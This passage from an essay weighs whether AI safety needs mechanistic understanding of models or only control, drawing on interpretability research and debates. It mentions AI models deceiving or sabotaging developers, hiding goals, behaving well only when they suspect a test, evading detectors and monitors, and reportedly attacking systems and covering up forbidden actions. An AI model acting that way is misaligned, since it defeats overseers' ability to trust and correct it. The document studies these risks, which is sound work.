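Suppose the clothing chain records whether each of 1,000 replies was in English or French, which takes 1,000 bits. A simple rule about countries and message length takes 100 bits to state and gets 20 replies wrong. Identifying each wrong reply takes about 10 bits, so the rule and its corrections take about 300 bits in total. An intricate rule takes 700 bits and gets every reply right. Both rules compress the data, and which is better depends on how much simplicity matters. Queloz and Beckmann give simplicity a weight λ and minimise L(D|M) + λL(M), where L(D|M) is the length of the corrections and L(M) is the length of the rule. With λ = 1, the simple rule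 is better because its total is about 300 bits, compared with 700 for the intricate rule. With λ = 0, only accuracy counts, so the intricate rule is better because it needs no corrections, although it may do worse on future messages if it fits accidents in the old ones.

Compression alone isn't enough, because it matters which structure the model captures. Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's records of the planets to three laws, which can be used to predict where Venus will be next month. Rewriting the records in shorthand would also have shortened them, but it wouldn't have made that prediction possible.

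Limited memory gives people one reason to prefer fairly simple models, and Queloz and Beckmann think much of the remaining pressure towards simplicity is social. We need to know whom to trust and whom to learn from, usually before we have seen much of how they perform, so we ask people to explain themselves. A doctor can earn a patient's trust with an understanding simple enough to explain in a short conversation, and a teacher can pass on an understanding that fits into a few lessons.

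Queloz and Beckmann expect that a system will reach "opaque understanding" if it doesn't have to show or teach what it has learned. Such understanding predicts very well but is too complex to communicate. They place many deep learning systems in this category, and an interpretability assistant trained only to predict another model's behaviour would probably belong there too. Its owners could then get useful answers about the other model without being able to read either network.

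The short list of concepts in Huang and colleagues' decoder imposes the missing pressure artificially, but it apparently leaves out some useful information. In one test, the decoder had to recognise that a disguised request would lead Llama to give dangerous instructions. It did so more than three times as often when it read the activations directly instead of the list.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests another approach, which is to reward the assistant for how well people perform after reading its answers. This is close to Queloz and Beckmann's standard, by which an explanation succeeds only if the hearer forms a model and can use it to be less surprised. The clothing chain could give some of its engineers written explanations of a hundred French replies and others only the logs, then ask both groups to predict the language of replies to new messages. If the first group did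 no better, they would have learned the reasons for a hundred replies without understanding how the chatbot chooses a language.

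## Does AI safety need understanding, or is control enough?

The clothing chain may not mind if nobody understands how its chatbot chooses a language, as long as customers can read its replies. AI safety researchers worry about worse faults, such as a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. Many of them hoped to rule out such faults by fully understanding how models work. Some of the best-known researchers have dropped that goal, and others think they did so too soon.

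### The case for partial understanding

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, explains why a team led by Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked out how a small network adds on circles, stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its argument is roughly this:

1. The research should help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) go well, and should pay off within about ten years.
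2. Nearly complete reverse-engineering of a leading model is still far out of reach.
3. Partial understanding is often enough to solve an important problem.
4. Researchers easily fool themselves about their progress unless they test it on a definite task.
5. So more researchers who share this aim should choose safety problems on which they can measure success, and use the simplest method that works.

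To support the second premise, the team points out that sparse autoencoders still leave errors that show no sign of going away, that self-repair confounds ablation results, and that models built to be interpretable cost too much. Leading models now also carry out long, multi-step tasks, which existing methods handle badly. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the most ambitious vision for interpretability was probably dead, because competition would push companies to deploy human-level AI before researchers could achieve that vision. He prefers to combine several imperfect safeguards.

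The fourth premise comes from the team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team judged the autoencoders largely by how accurately they rebuilt activations. But nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful, so the team learned little from reducing it.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the problem. In the main example, the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers subtracted a simple vector to show that a perfect test score was misleading. They needed only one causal fact for this, far less than they would have needed to show that the model was safe. But Nanda doesn't expect interpretability, or any other single method, to show that a model is safe.

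### Can a task test understanding?

Google DeepMind uses "proxy task" to mean something researchers can measure now that stands in for a problem with future models. For example, to prepare for models with hidden goals, one group trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it.

Google DeepMind argues that tasks like this can test understanding itself. Anyone who claims to understand a behaviour can use their explanation to predict what an intervention will do, then test the prediction. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

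Woodward would approve of this test, but one successful prediction is a low standard. The chatbot's engineers could correctly predict that subtracting their vector would stop the French replies, even though they understood very little. The test is harder to pass if the prediction concerns cases unlike the ones that suggested the explanation. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that every success counts as understanding. It classifies the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as using the model's internals for control, not as interpretability. So the team could accept nearly everything coherence theorists say about understanding and still deny that safety always requires it.

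Another weakness of the hidden-goal task is that researchers had access to the training data, which included a few obviously suspicious documents, so some researchers could succeed with little more than a clever search. Google DeepMind warns that researchers who try too hard to do well on a proxy task may stop making progress on the problem it stands for. Its example is a detector that catches a lie only when the model has written something like "I should lie now". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes such a statement for 95 per cent of its lies in a test. The detector catches 95 per cent of them. If a later model does so for only 5 per cent of its lies, the same detector catches only 5 per cent.

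The team recommends regularly asking how a task could differ from the real aim, and testing on different kinds of data. But it is hard to choose the right data without some idea of what the detector responds to. Smith and colleagues removed the questions from their data on harmful requests because a feature had led them to notice question marks. A little understanding made their measurements more trustworthy, so even someone who cares only about control has a reason to want some.

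### The case for full understanding

A few days after Google DeepMind's essay appeared, Leo Gao, whose group at OpenAI trained the sparse models, defended the older goal of fully understanding networks. He gives two reasons for pursuing it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

One reason to want understanding is that a model's behaviour may fit several explanations equally well. A model might behave well because it has good aims, or because it is waiting for a better chance to misbehave. Gao compares this to finding a fault in ordinary software. A programmer can print a few values as the program runs and try to guess from them what is going wrong, or she can use a debugger to pause the program and inspect any value. Gao says programmers who start using a debugger suddenly notice wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making.

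This is a good argument for looking inside models, but a weaker one for understanding them fully. Programmers use debuggers on programs they only partly understand. Researchers lack only the labels that a debugger shows beside each value, and they may need just some of them to decide between two explanations.

People can also overestimate how much looking inside a model adds. *Pando* (2026) describes a test in which models learn to make decisions by a rule the researchers chose. Some of the models also learn to explain their decisions correctly, some learn to cite a false rule that uses none of the same information, and some give no explanation. If a model will accurately describe its rule when asked, questioning it can work as well as any internal tool. The value of an internal tool therefore depends on how much it helps with models that give a false explanation or none, which are the models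 Gao worries about.

Gao's other reason is that knowledge of how a safety method works is more likely to apply to future models, which may be very different from today's.

He also argues that ambitious work has ways to measure progress. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with the values their explanation predicts and check whether the model performs as well as before, or they can apply causal scrubbing to a circuit. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has proposed, so researchers use weaker measures and gradually make them stricter. In 2022, a well-known circuit for a simple behaviour in GPT-2 Small included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his group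 trained new models that were easier to interpret.

Google DeepMind and Gao both care more about future models than present ones, both say that research needs feedback from measurements, and neither assumes that a complete explanation is possible. Google DeepMind even wants some ambitious work to continue. They disagree about which measurements show progress. Gao counts a simpler and more faithful circuit in a small model as progress even if nobody can use it yet, on the grounds that researchers would learn from a fully interpretable GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Google DeepMind would judge the circuit by what it lets people do, and suspects that many findings about small models are quirks of those models.

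The research on arithmetic gives each side some support, because findings from the small networks carried over to Llama's use of circles but not to how it adds months.

### Curiosity

Richard Ngo, commenting on Google DeepMind's essay, doubted that people who plan for a payoff within ten years make the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) similarly describes Venice, where glassmakers were selling excellent spectacles by 1600. In 1609 Galileo ground Venetian glass into lenses for a telescope and showed the city's senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives people a comparable chance to find out what thinking is.

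People remember Galileo because his curiosity led to discoveries, so his case is weak evidence of how often curiosity does. After a reader objected, Bau also added that Galileo already had a question in mind, whether the earth goes round the sun. Google DeepMind accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do so because they enjoy it. Rohin Shah replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from small improvements.

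Ngo replied that small improvements in safety depend on luck, since people who don't understand the problem can easily make it worse. His argument is about safety, whereas Bau's main argument is that he would want to know what thinking is even if safety didn't require it.

### Are models too complicated to explain?

Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Hiscott reject Gao's goal for another reason. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather, and that people should study it from the top down, as meteorologists do when they predict storms without following molecules.

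They also argue that a leading model is too large for a paragraph to capture everything it does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would be about a billion times shorter than the model. If it captured everything the model does, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model in the first place. This seems right, but an explanation doesn't have to capture everything. For example, a paragraph can explain how a dictionary works even though the dictionary itself can't be shortened to a paragraph.

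Their point about exceptions is harder to answer. A short explanation leaves out rare cases, and those are often the dangerous ones. They cite a study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months finding the parts responsible for one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those parts did it less well.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them. Steering vectors are an example. But these patterns leave out exceptions too, which is one reason steering sometimes backfires. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that a method that starts from the model's overall behaviour is at least more likely to reveal such failures.

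Studying a system from the top down can still produce understanding. Meteorologists understand storms because they know how pressure, heat and moisture depend on one another, and a coherence theorist has no reason to require a description of individual molecules. Researchers would have a connected account of a model if they found similar relations among its broad patterns of activity, but not if they had only a collection of separate vectors that each change one behaviour.

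Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that a network works in steps people can grasp. Several studies from late 2026 give more reason for hope. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on single neurons too early. In the image classifier that many of them studied, almost no neurons in the last layer had a recognisable role. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent did. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire. Another Goodfire paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that people can describe a language model's neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

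*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a version of Llama is active for questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron promotes the word "John", which links these seemingly unrelated subjects because it fits both John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In at most about 1 per cent of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

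If these results hold up, Gao's project is more feasible than Hendrycks and Hiscott thought. But a description of every neuron would be a very long list, and researchers would still have to find out how the neurons work together. Shone and Dunlap found that recalling even one fact usually involves many neurons.

### Proofs about a limited set of inputs

A goal between full understanding and mere control is to repair models as reliably as engineers repair the most critical software. Researchers would have to find the mechanism responsible for a fault, change it without damaging anything else, and then prove that the fault can't recur for any input in a clearly defined set. Programmers can prove that one part of a web browser never misuses the computer's memory, even though they can't prove that the whole browser will never crash.

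Here is how such a proof might work for the chatbot. Suppose the engineers have shown that its preference for French over English is

s = 3c − 2m,

where c is the strength of the France feature and m is how strongly the network registers that the message is in English. The chatbot replies in French only if s is greater than zero. If c never exceeds 1, and m is at least 2 for every English message of 20 to 30 words, then s is at most 3 − 4 = −1. No such message can get a French reply, and the engineers know this without having tested them all. They couldn't have tested them all anyway. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible strings of 20 words.

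The engineers also don't need to find the only correct explanation of the chatbot. If two circuits can produce French, the proof has to cover both, and an automatic search for counterexamples should find any circuit they missed.

It is hard to show that m is at least 2 for every such message, because m depends on everything the network computed earlier. Attention is especially hard for current proof methods to handle. A proof also needs a set of inputs that people can define precisely. If that set is English messages of 20 to 30 words, the proof guarantees nothing about a message of 31 words, and the worst failures may come from situations nobody thought to include.

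An ability theorist could say that engineers with such a proof understand the chatbot's behaviour within those limits, since they can answer every question about when it will reply in French. I would hesitate to agree if a computer had produced the proof and nobody could follow it. The engineers would know that the fault was gone but not why, much as Cleo knew which switches lit the lamp but not why they did.

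### Would an explained fix last longer?

Gao's argument about future models is the strongest practical reason to want more than control. A safety method has to work in situations that nobody has tested. People can't tell which of those situations will break it unless they know why it works and can check whether that reason still applies. Gao compares working without this knowledge to fixing software by changing vaguely relevant settings until the fault disappears.

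Nanda gave Wiblin an example of how this can go wrong. ROME can make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but Nanda thinks this is less like replacing the old fact than like adding ten new records to a database that still contains the original. If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower to an edited model and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the model may answer "Rome". Anyone who knew that the edit had overpowered the old fact without removing it could have expected errors like this. Mistaking such an edit for deletion would be far more serious if the knowledge concerned biological weapons and developers released the model believing that the knowledge was gone.

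One reader of Google DeepMind's essay asked whether Anthropic had considered steering Sonnet 4.5 to think it was always being tested, since it behaved perfectly when it suspected a test. That might have worked until Claude Opus 4.5, whose good behavior seems to have depended much less on suspecting a test. A company that relied on this method without understanding why it worked would have had no particular reason to expect the change.

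Unexplained methods can stay in use for a long time, however. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They could rely on it because millions of people had taken it and human bodies change very slowly. Developers replace their models every few months, which may be too soon for a method to build up a comparable record on any of them.

Gao claims that an explained method is more likely to keep working, but explaining a method doesn't change how it behaves. Lauren's dryer responds to a kick in the same way whether or not she knows about the loose wire. An explanation helps people choose methods that should last and predict when one is about to fail. The sparse models that write Python are good evidence of the second benefit, since researchers used a circuit to predict that long lists would cause mistakes.

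There is less evidence that methods with interpretable parts last longer. Probes built from sparse autoencoder features mostly did worse than hoped on unfamiliar inputs. As a partial exception, Google DeepMind mentions that Nguyen and colleagues found such features better for detecting personal information, though not when all the text was in English. None of this quite tests Gao's claim. A probe made of named features is easier to describe than an ordinary probe, but its builders may not understand any better why it works.

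*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) provides a closer test by comparing two ways to predict whether steering will succeed. One is a probe that reads the activations at a single word and layer. The other, called SteerBoost, uses measurements of how the steering vector's effect spreads through several words and layers. SteerBoost's advantage grew substantially on concepts that were not in the training data. The paper's explanation is that SteerBoost's measurements depend more on how a vector disturbs the network than on which concept it represents. So information about what happens inside the network carried over to new cases better than a correlation did. But SteerBoost is still a trained predictor, and it doesn't explain why one vector's effect spreads and another's doesn't.

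Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary result that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether the feature will steer behaviour. However, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting failures on unfamiliar inputs is still a significant challenge for interpretability. One of the more promising methods it discusses checks whether a model treats slightly altered versions of an input alike, which people can do without any account of the mechanism.

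*Position* (2026) recommends changing the inputs so that the proposed mechanism should still work but shortcuts no longer do. The chatbot's engineers could write long messages about Lyon and short ones that mention no place, to separate the effect of the country from that of message length. To test Gao's claim, researchers would need to find two fixes that work equally well on one model, only one of which they can explain, and try both on later models. None of these studies does that. For now, there is better evidence that explanations help people foresee failures than that explained methods fail less often.

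A model trained not to set off a detector may learn to hide what the detector looks for. Some commenters on Gao's essay hope that a fuller understanding would be harder to evade, but that too is untested.

### What the laboratories are doing

Anthropic, which for years had the best-known programme of ambitious interpretability, has moved towards Google DeepMind's position. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's team, which had previously aimed to understand fully how models work, now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic research, including work that describes models at several levels of abstraction. Shone and Dunlap also did their study of neurons in an Anthropic research programme.

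OpenAI's position is less clear. Gao stresses that his essay gives only his own opinion. But The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Anthropic made the change partly because reading a model's written reasoning, one of the simplest ways to monitor it, is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, developers will have to look inside models more often. Lindsey sees the trend as a reason to build better monitors, which may not require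 fully understanding any mechanism.

Developers also have to explain what went wrong after an incident. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. According to Lindsey, investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led it to act. Investigators can't learn either from a steering vector that prevents the next attack. They need to understand why the model did one particular thing, as the chatbot's engineers did when they swapped Lyon for Leeds.
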